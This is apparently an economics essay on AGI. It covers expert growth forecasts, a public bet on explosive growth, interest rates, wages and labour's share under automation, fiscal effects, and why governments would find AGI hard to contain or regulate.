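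Participants gave forecasts for the future they expected and for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and writes prize-worthy books. Robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. This scenario comes close to AGI that can do both cognitive and physical tasks, but it covers most tasks rather than all.

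| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast is close to 10 per cent. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, so it has little effect on their overall forecasts.

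The sample has some weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, and just two of the economists in the final sample came from the group chosen for being well known. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and location, which made little difference, but they couldn't correct for other traits that make someone willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI.

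### Why near-AGI barely moves the forecasts

The forecasts for 2025–29 are low because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, and most of those years come before AI reaches that level. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more surprising. Under this scenario, economists expect growth of only 3.5 per cent in those years, although machines that surpass people at most tasks would have existed for at least 15 years.

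Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought rapid AI progress might itself slow growth, through social unrest or many people leaving the workforce. The median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4 per cent a year in the rapid scenario, half a percentage point faster than GDP.

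The economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent growth is also high compared with official projections. Two of these put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, because the workforce will hardly be growing. The forecast therefore implies that AI and everything else the economists have in mind will more than double the growth rate.

Even so, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' growth rates would make GDP in 2050 about 25 per cent higher with rapid progress than in their all-things-considered forecast. Korinek and colleagues get a bigger gain by 2030 from AI that does half of cognitive work, without robots. The weak-link formula gives a gain of 19 to 50 per cent for cognitive work alone, before any worker changes jobs. For AI that also does most physical work to produce so small a gain, adoption would have to be far from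 complete after 20 years, or a few remaining tasks would have to hold back almost everything else. Either is possible, but neither seems likely enough to be the central forecast.

The economists also made very confident forecasts about a situation that has never occurred. Their median 90th-percentile forecast for growth in 2045–49 in the rapid scenario was 7 per cent, so the typical economist saw only a one-in-ten chance of faster growth. If the upper half of their uncertainty follows a bell curve, this implies about a 1 per cent chance of double-digit growth. The same calculation gives about 7 per cent for the AI experts, whose 90th percentile was 9.3 per cent. Pooling the economists' individual forecasts widens the range, because a few of them expected much faster growth than the rest, but the pooled 90th percentile is still only 8.4 per cent.

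Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on past data because the survey displayed charts of it prominently. On a chart of US growth since 1980, 3.5 per cent looks high and 15 per cent implausible.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and conclude that he is wrong. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation, disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario for 16 per cent, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities for only 0.3 per cent.

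The result partly reflects who answered. If nearly everyone thinks rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, their estimates of how likely it is hardly affect expected growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If rapid progress added 15 points, the same move would raise expected growth by 2 points.

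The survey shows that these economists don't think AI progress matters much for growth and that they disagree about the economics. It can't show why they differ from the executives who expect 10 or 15 per cent growth, because people with such views were rare in the sample. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could imagine quite different machines from the same scenario. Some participants assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than the scenario described, which would have lowered their growth forecasts.

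### A bet at four to one

In August 2026 five people put money on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total that US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within one year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. (Imas, Moll's co-author, is not a party to it.)

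The fast side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics one day include them in the population.

At these odds the fast side gains $4 for every $1 it risks, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. MacAskill could therefore take that side while thinking that Moll will probably win. An economist who shared the average view in Karger and colleagues' survey would take Moll's side. They would put the chance of rapid progress at 14 per cent, which is too low for the fast side to break even, even if rapid progress were certain to bring 15 per cent growth.

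The threshold is also high. If growth were 14 per cent a year for seven years, Americans would become two and a half times as rich, and the fast side would still lose the bet. But in the extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues' model, the fast side would win at the start of 2030, without any robots.

Money is worth less to people in a booming economy than in a stagnant one, so someone who thought a boom had a 20 per cent chance and cared only about personal gain would want better odds than four to one to bet on it. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to charity. The stakes are also small enough that the participants may care more about making their views public than about the money.

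### What interest rates imply

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow to invest. Both should push up interest rates years before the boom arrives.

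The standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θg

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. US government bonds that run for 30 years and protect lenders against inflation paid roughly 2.5 per cent in 2025. Investors as a group were clearly not counting on double-digit growth.

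But the rates can't rule out a moderate chance of it. Suppose growth will be 2 per cent for the next five years, after which there is some chance that it jumps to 10 per cent for the following 25. Otherwise it stays at 2 per cent. With the same values of ρ and θ, a 30-year bond should pay:

| Chance of the jump | Interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
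| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.7% |

A 20 per cent chance of 25 years of very fast growth raises the interest rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Savers value a bond mainly for what it will pay if they turn out to be poor, so its price depends mostly on the slow-growth outcome. Changes in government borrowing or in the number of people saving for retirement can easily move rates by as much.

The formula also assumes that bond buyers expect to share in the boom. Workers who thought AGI would take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Low rates are therefore good evidence that few investors think an AI boom is nearly certain, but they are compatible with the 20 per cent chance at which the bet breaks even.

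## What would change for workers, owners and states without an intelligence explosion?

Workers could lose ground to owners of capital long before growth became explosive. In the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario, AI does only about a fifth of cognitive work and the economy grows by 5.4 per cent in the year to 2030, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 56 per cent within four years. Korinek and colleagues note that this is only slightly less than the fall in the US labour share over the four decades after 1980.

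### How wages can rise and then collapse

Automation pushes wages both down and up. It lowers demand for people in the tasks machines take over, but it also makes those tasks cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the tasks people still do. Jones suggests that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its pay, as with radiologists, while automating all of them lowers it, as with Uber drivers.

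Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when the first effect overtakes the second. They define AGI as AI that can do every task people can do, though their main model covers only cognitive tasks and leaves physical ones to an extension. In the model, people can do every task, and machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises over time. At first, people do only what machines can't. Eventually too few of these tasks remain to employ everyone. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

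One of their examples has ten units of capital for every worker and sets σ, which measures how easily one task substitutes for another, at 0.2. Their equations give these results, with output and wages both starting at 1:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
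| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages peak at nearly seven times their starting level, when machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks. They then fall 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent, even though only people can do the rest. Weak links therefore protect workers less than they might seem to. Even if a few human tasks hold back the whole economy, they pay well only while there are too few people to do them.

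The example holds the capital stock fixed, but people would respond to automation by building more machines. With 100 units of capital per worker, wages would stay above a machine's earnings until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines eventually take over every task, workers lose the race however much people save.

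Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, as in the past, wages rise forever. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow at first but collapse before full automation. If full automation takes only five years, the collapse starts in year 3, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024). In the fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then grow again once investment has made labour scarce.

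The fourth scenario seems closest to what an AGI limited to cognitive tasks would do. A recovery in the average wage might not help everyone. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most workers lose out.

### The cost of a machine as a ceiling on wages

When a machine can do every part of a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs to use. Erdil and Besiroglu's prices give a rough idea of that limit on wages. If investors want a return of 6.5 per cent a year and equipment loses a fifth of its value each year, using a machine costs 26.5 per cent of its price annually, plus electricity.

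| What replaces the worker | Price | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware only | $15,000 | about $4,000 a year |
| The same hardware and an industrial robot | $115,000 | about $30,000 a year |
| Ten times the hardware and a robot | $250,000 | about $66,000 a year |

The ceiling would be even lower if the machine worked day and night. But at the highest price, many workers would keep their present pay. Wages would therefore not necessarily collapse immediately after AGI, but they would depend on the price of machines, which has tended to fall.

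The ceiling limits pay but not the number of jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still works after full automation, because a person willing to work for what a machine costs is as useful to an employer as the machine. In practice, many people might not want to work for so little, or minimum-wage laws might forbid it.

How well people could live on such a wage would depend on prices. Korinek suggests in an NBER summary that labour, robots and computers might become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Workers would then find it harder to afford a home, even if electronics cost almost nothing. In Korinek and Suh's model, fixed inputs can deepen the fall in wages, while automated research raises the returns to both labour and capital.

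Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model has a similar ceiling. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows.

Workers need not be poor even if labour's share of income falls close to zero. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year and output per person by 10 per cent, wages are 2.7 times as high after 50 years, but labour's share has fallen from 60 per cent to about 1.4 per cent and almost all income goes to owners.

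Societies could also choose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything, much as they would if customers strongly preferred goods provided by people. Slowing automation could also benefit workers significantly, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

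### Why pay would diverge by 2030

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios cover an earlier stage, when AI does at most about half of cognitive work. The wage and income figures in this table compare the start of 2030 with an economy without AI:

| | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 56% | 45% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | 0.3% lower | 11.5% lower |
| Wages in other jobs | 5.9% higher | 33.6% higher |
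| Total labour income | 1.4% higher | 0.5% higher |
| Total capital income | 19% higher | 81% higher |
| Unemployment, all workers | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, machines take over 27 per cent of the work people used to do. That alone would cut labour's share from 60 to about 44 per cent, since all the pay for an automated task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker. The cost disease then shifts spending towards the tasks people still do, which raises labour's share to 49 per cent. But the economy can't build machines fast enough to meet demand, so their owners earn a higher return and labour's share ends up at 45 per cent.

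Wages diverge because AI does only the cognitive workers' jobs. The economy needs more electricians and carers as it grows, and their pay rises by a third. Cognitive workers compete for fewer jobs and have trouble moving to other occupations, where the model assumes their job search is less than a quarter as effective as in normal times.

Unemployment rises because people struggle to change occupation and because pay adjusts slowly. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are out of work. If their pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6 per cent would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, their wages would be 3 per cent higher than without AI, but 24 per cent would be unemployed. Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed estimate of how fast pay adjusts, so the total harm to cognitive workers is more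 certain than the split between lower pay and lost jobs.

The average wage depends heavily on how fast the economy can add capital. It rises by 9.7 per cent in the main version, but falls by 9.2 per cent if capital responds one third as strongly to its return.

Whether workers benefit also depends on how much better AI is than the workers it replaces. Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that automation could benefit workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. The Anthropic Institute's model supports this. Its extreme scenario assumes that AI raises productivity by 123 per cent on the tasks it does. By the model's equations, a gain of less than about 80 per cent would lower the average wage, assuming displaced workers found new jobs at once. Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI, because it would take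 their tasks without making other things much cheaper.

The model probably understates some losses. In it, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, with no penalty for lost seniority or skills. The model also leaves out financial crises and the fall in spending that mass unemployment might cause. It has no robots, so it can't be used to predict how manual workers would fare under an AGI that does physical tasks, although such an AGI would put a ceiling on their wages too.

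The economy in the extreme scenario could afford to compensate cognitive workers for their losses. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore these workers' total income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. But governments have never made transfers on that scale in response to new technology, and they mostly failed to compensate the American regions that lost industries to Chinese imports.

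### Fifteen years at 2 or 5 per cent

Even moderately faster growth could leave a wide gap between workers' and owners' incomes. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's initial output of 100. Over the next 15 years, output could grow by 2 per cent a year with labour's share unchanged, or by 5 per cent a year while labour's share falls to 45 per cent.

| | Start | 2% growth, 60% labour share | 5% growth, 45% labour share |
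|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 135 | 208 |
| Total labour income | 60 | 81 | 94 |
| Total capital income | 40 | 54 | 114 |

With faster growth, workers as a group end up with 16 per cent more than they would have had, and owners with more than twice as much. Owners get over four fifths of the extra output. If workers' share of output fell to 39 per cent, they would have the same amount as without the faster growth.

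If labour's share fell to 45 per cent at once, workers would earn less for nearly ten years than they would on the slow path. After five years they would be 13 per cent behind. They would eventually be better off in the faster economy, but they might vote against it long before then.

Workers and owners overlap, since many workers own shares through pension funds. But capital is much less evenly spread than labour, because everyone starts with roughly the same number of working hours. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, which found that automation can increase wealth inequality by giving capital owners a larger share of the gains.

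### Taxes and public debt

For governments that rely on taxing wages, the tax base would grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income. In the 15-year example, it would collect 32 with slow growth and 45 with fast growth. Fast growth would therefore give it 40 per cent more revenue, though that revenue would be 22 per cent of output rather than 24 per cent.

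A programme funded entirely by a payroll tax would do worse. In the extreme scenario for 2030, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so the tax would raise almost no extra revenue. Meanwhile, unemployment would have tripled, and the government would have to pay carers, police officers and builders about a third more. The government would need to tax capital more heavily or find money elsewhere, even though the country was much richer.

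In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) calls for rethinking social insurance so that it doesn't depend on having a job. He mentions a universal basic income and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the income from machines. Governments could also steer innovation towards technologies that raise the pay of the lowest earners, but he warns that this becomes less effective as labour's role in the economy shrinks. Steering may therefore be more useful before AGI than after.

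Faster growth could make public debt easier to bear, but only if interest rates stayed low. If taxes cover all spending except interest, debt as a share of GDP is multiplied each year by

(1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

For a government that starts with debt equal to 100 per cent of GDP, this gives:

| Growth | Interest rate after inflation | Debt after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 108% of GDP |
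| 5% | 2.5% | 70% of GDP |
| 5% | 6% | 115% of GDP |

The 6 per cent rate comes from the earlier formula for interest rates, with the same assumptions about impatience and how people value extra income. At that rate, faster growth leaves the debt burden slightly higher than slow growth does. Korinek expects investment in AI to push rates up and saving by worried workers to push them down.

After full automation, interest rates would probably rise. Korinek puts the interest rate in a machine economy at A − δ, which is output per unit of capital minus depreciation. The economy grows more slowly, at sA − δ, because people invest only a share s of their output. In the model by Korinek and Suh that gave 18 per cent growth, the interest rate would be 40 per cent. A government that owed a year's GDP at that rate would need a surplus before interest of nearly a fifth of GDP to stop its debt from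 growing faster than the economy. Long-term bonds issued at today's rates would delay the problem, and a tax on such profitable capital could raise a lot of revenue.

### Countries that own computing power and countries that rent it

A government can tax those who gain from AI at home, but usually not those abroad. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from office work for foreign companies, which then switch to AI that costs $4 billion a year. The companies save $6 billion, the AI's owners receive $4 billion, and the country loses $10 billion. Its workers could do other work and its own firms could use the cheaper AI too, but no one abroad would have to compensate it. Korinek writes in an NBER summary that no effective mechanism exists for such compensation between countries, and he fears that AI could reverse decades of progress in global development.

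Low wages would protect some workers for a while. A robot that costs $30,000 a year to use would not replace a factory worker who earns $5,000, but AI that costs $4,000 a year could replace an accountant who earns $10,000. Countries that sell office work might therefore suffer before those that sell manufactured goods. But a country that kept its workers because machines were too expensive would also miss the faster growth from automation. If one country grew by 5 per cent a year and another by 2 per cent, the first country's output relative to the second's would rise by more than half in 15 years.

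Renting AI from abroad would raise a country's output, but part of the income would go to the AI's foreign owners. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies already rely on precarious data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer ones capture the value. They object to pursuing growth in wealthy countries generally, but their point about ownership doesn't depend on that. A country without data centres could still share in the profits by buying shares in foreign AI companies, if it had the savings.

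### Damage needs only one weak link

AI could also do serious harm before it raised growth much. Jones points out that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may also speed up the risks. An economy has to automate nearly all of its essential tasks to get most of the benefits, but damage to a single one can do great harm.

For example, suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ is ½. Doubling the output of one task raises total output by 5 per cent, and making that task's output unlimited raises total output by 11 per cent. But cutting that task's output by 90 per cent lowers total output by 47 per cent.

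Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. It couldn't build houses or care for patients, so its effect on growth would be limited, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Moll and Imas also say AI-driven cyber incidents could destroy value. Some of the damage might not show up in GDP, because GDP counts repairs as output and doesn't subtract the value of what an attack destroyed.

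The numerical example exaggerates the danger from brief disruptions. Losing 47 per cent of output for a week would reduce annual output by about 0.9 per cent. Banks and power companies also have backup systems, and defenders could use the same AI to find weaknesses first. The asymmetry is more worrying for harm that nobody can quickly repair, such as a pandemic. Some benefits could also come before full automation. Conversable Economist suggests that AI might help researchers make faster progress against cancer and other health risks, which could matter a great deal to people even if it had little effect on GDP.

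Jones uses standard estimates of the value of a life to ask how much is worth spending on safety. US policy analysts often value preventing one death at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones warns that this simple calculation ignores whether the spending would work. He considers it easy to justify a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year in the United States. Since AI companies don't bear all the risks they create, he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety.

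## Why would AGI be hard to contain?

A government worried about lost wages or accidents could compensate people afterwards, or it could try to contain AGI. Containment means restricting a technology to chosen actors, uses or countries, or holding back its deployment. Governments could also try to stop anyone from building AGI.

A country can by itself limit how AGI is used within its borders. For example, it can require a human doctor to approve every prescription, whatever AI exists elsewhere. To limit who has AGI, governments and companies would have to guard both the software and the hardware. Keeping anyone from building AGI would require restraint from every country able to build it. If any of these policies worked, people could keep growth bounded by choice, even if nothing else in the economy limited it.

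### Suleyman's dilemma

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues that AI and synthetic biology are so powerful that societies have to contain them, but that people have hardly ever contained a useful technology for long. He defines containment broadly as the ability to control, limit or if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development. Ottoman rulers restricted printing and English textile workers smashed machines, but both technologies spread.

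Suleyman expects AI to be especially hard to contain because it improves quickly, has uses everywhere and gives small groups abilities that only large ones had before. National rivalry, profit and scientists' desire to publish all push it forward. He also fears that a state with enough surveillance to contain AI could become a tyranny. He concludes that containment looks impossible but has to be made to work, and he suggests ten steps, including audits, treaties and using the few chip suppliers to gain time.

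The historical part of his argument probably overstates how hard containment is, because people remember the technologies that spread and mostly forget those that were abandoned early. The need for containment is also not evidence that it can work. The case that AGI would be hard to contain therefore has to rest on how it would spread and who would gain from it.

### Copying a model and running it

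A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion of them, according to Epoch AI. If each one takes up a byte, the file is about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but a thief could get the finished model by copying the file.

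Running the model is much more expensive. If each AGI needs one high-end chip, as assumed earlier, a thief with 1,000 chips could run 1,000 AGI workers. That could be enough for a criminal group to do great damage by attacking one weak link, but it would add almost nothing to a national economy. A leak could therefore spread the dangers of AGI widely while most of the growth stayed with the owners of large data centres. This makes it easier for governments to limit growth than to limit danger.

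### The falling cost of a given capability

Even without theft, more people could build AGI each year, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. In computer vision, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance every 16 months by one estimate and every 9 months by another, both cited by Erdil and Besiroglu. The price of hardware also halves about every two and a half years.

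If those trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would later cost:

| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | $19 million | $350,000 |
| 9 months | $2.5 million | $6,000 |

More recent estimates are no more precise. Tadepalli's pooled figure of 2.5 times a year for AI in general matches the faster row, but the estimates behind it differ tenfold. The price of using AI has fallen even faster. In a 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that training costs were falling 60 per cent a year. He predicted that within ten years most hobbyists could afford training runs that only the largest companies could afford in 2023.

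Any of these trends might slow down over ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the trends could continue much further because the human brain achieves its performance with very little energy and data. If AI ever became that efficient, a government trying to stop anyone from training AGI would have to monitor an enormous number of small computers.

Any fixed legal limit on training runs would also become less effective as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could restrict runs above about 10²⁷ operations, which need so much hardware that regulators could find them. But to keep the same capability out of reach, regulators would have to cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level every two and a half to four and a half years, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules.

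Governments could limit who has the best AI for longer than they could limit who has AGI. The companies with the most computing power also benefit from better algorithms, so they could stay ahead even after many others had AI that matched human workers. But human-level AGI would be enough for economic growth.

### Four months behind

Many people can get a capable model without training or stealing one, because companies give them away. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

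Other measures put the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matches a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because companies tune their models to do well on tests they can see.

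Even the largest of these estimates is short compared with the time it takes to agree on a treaty or build a power station. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two recent open models can do many of the paid coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Models also needn't stay in data centres. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI within a year.

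A company can't take back a model once it has published it. But open models follow soon after the best closed ones because a few companies, most of the leading ones Chinese, choose to publish their best work and have enough chips to produce it. These companies could stop, or the Chinese government could make the Chinese ones stop if it came to see open models as a military risk. AGI would probably be widely available within a year if companies kept publishing as they do now, but governments have more influence over that choice than over the progress of algorithms.

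### The same ability helps and harms

Governments can't easily spread the useful abilities of AI while holding back the dangerous ones, because they are often the same. For example, software developers fix a security flaw by publishing a change to their code, and users get the update some time later. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, read such changes for six releases of the Firefox browser and turned them into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the update, at about $1,000 per release. A programmer checking that a fix works needs much the same understanding of the flaw.

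While testing OpenAI's defences, the company's AI agents found a previously unknown weakness in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported it and Brotli's developers released a fix, but an attacker who found it first could have used it to run code on other people's computers.

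Companies can block dangerous requests to models they run themselves, but not to a model that someone has downloaded and altered. Useful and dangerous skills would overlap more in AGI than in current models. A machine that can do any job can also do the work of a forger or a weapons engineer, and it would be hard to remove those skills without also removing useful ones such as chemistry and handwriting.

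### Who gains by going first

Suppose two countries can each deploy AGI or hold back. A country that deploys it gains 50, but each deployment also creates a risk of accidents, attacks or an arms race, which reduces each country's payoff by 40.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −40, B: 10 |
| **A deploys** | A: 10, B: −40 | A: −30, B: −30 |

A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A is better off by 10 if it deploys, because it gets the whole gain and bears only half the harm. B is in the same position, so both deploy and each loses 30, although neither would lose anything if both held back.

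The result depends on how much harm each deployment does. If each deployment did 60 in harm to each country, neither would want to deploy even if the other held back. If it did only 20, both countries would be better off if both deployed, and they would have no reason to contain AGI. With two countries, the dilemma arises when the harm to each is between half the gain and the whole gain; with ten, the lower limit falls to a tenth of the gain. Containment therefore gets harder as more countries become able to build AGI.

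Real governments would have to guess these numbers, and the possible gains are very large. A country that deployed AGI alone might also gain a decisive military advantage, which would make holding back more dangerous for its rival. For these reasons, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Countries cooperate on arms control, but more of them have still acquired nuclear weapons.

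A treaty with inspections could change the incentives. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a country that deployed AGI secretly, any penalty above 20 would outweigh the 10 it gains by cheating. But the penalty would be hard to impose if cheating had already made that country the stronger one.

### Technologies that people held back

Restraint has sometimes worked. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. This is partly because inspectors can look for the facilities that enrich uranium, and because countries don't make money from owning a bomb.

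Nuclear power is a case of partial restraint. It supplied about 17 per cent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9 per cent today. US regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, but France and China built many. Economists disagree about how much of the decline was due to regulation and how much to cost. Either way, nobody can build a reactor in secret, few companies can build one, and a country that refuses nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead.

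Human cloning has been better contained. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the thirty years since. Dozens of countries ban it. But there was never much money in it, because people who want children have other options. The method was also unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, broke a similar taboo when he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no industry followed.

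Genetically modified crops show the limits of restraint by one region. European farmers grow almost none, while farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares. The crops are relatively easy to control because fields are easy to inspect and few companies sell the seeds. But Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its livestock, so it has restricted growing the crops more than using them. If Europe refused AGI, it could likewise buy goods that AGI had made elsewhere, and most of the growth would happen elsewhere too.

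AGI has some of the features that made it possible to restrain earlier technologies, since its data centres are visible and its chips come from few suppliers. But a country that refused AGI could give up several times its present output, whereas refusing nuclear power or genetically modified crops cost countries at most a small part of their income.

The closest precedent for AGI in economic value may be the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned the export of key machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that from the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally, until Britain gave up and repealed the bans. Smuggling a loom was much harder than copying an AI system's files would be. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that one such case is weak evidence, because few technologies have seemed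 likely to raise output tenfold.

### Regulation as a brake on growth

Governments often slow a technology without trying to stop it. In its summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, Epoch AI counts regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, along with slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI to do what its users intend.

Besides limiting large training runs, governments could ban unsupervised AI from certain work, such as in courts and hospitals. This would legally reserve some tasks for people, even if machines could do them. Governments could also interpret copyright so strictly that developers couldn't train on most existing text and images, which would make AI less profitable to develop.

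Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Governments would have to enforce the rules across most of the world for decades, while the rewards for breaking or repealing them grew and the cost of training AI fell. They grant that a large, visible accident could frighten people into acting.

In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy counters that enough regulations together could prevent explosive growth, though he doesn't think any one of them would. In much of the United States, anyone selling new cars has to go through a dealer. Builders need planning permission, new drugs need clinical trials, and doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He expects governments to update these rules for AGI eventually, through the slow process of democratic politics.

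Liability and public opinion can slow a technology even where it is legal. A hospital might keep a person in charge of every decision because it fears lawsuits, and a city might refuse driverless buses because voters like the drivers. Besiroglu accepts that regulation has arguably held back nuclear energy, human genetic manipulation and gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), but replies that none of these offered gains close to those from AGI. He also fears that people would lose political influence once employers no longer needed their work, so the owners of AI would end up writing the rules. Clancy objects that this assumes AI is already powerful enough to overturn politics, which it would not be if the bottlenecks held it back.

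The two sides are partly answering different questions. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation would prevent growth of 30 per cent a year for decades. Keeping growth in single digits for 15 years would take much less regulation. In the earlier example where people kept a quarter of all tasks, an eightfold rise in output over eight years was explosive growth. If licences, trials and lawsuits stretched the same rise over 40 years, growth would be 5.3 per cent a year. Regulation wouldn't have to be worldwide or permanent to slow growth this much in one country, and rich countries have stretched out the adoption of valuable technologies for that long before.

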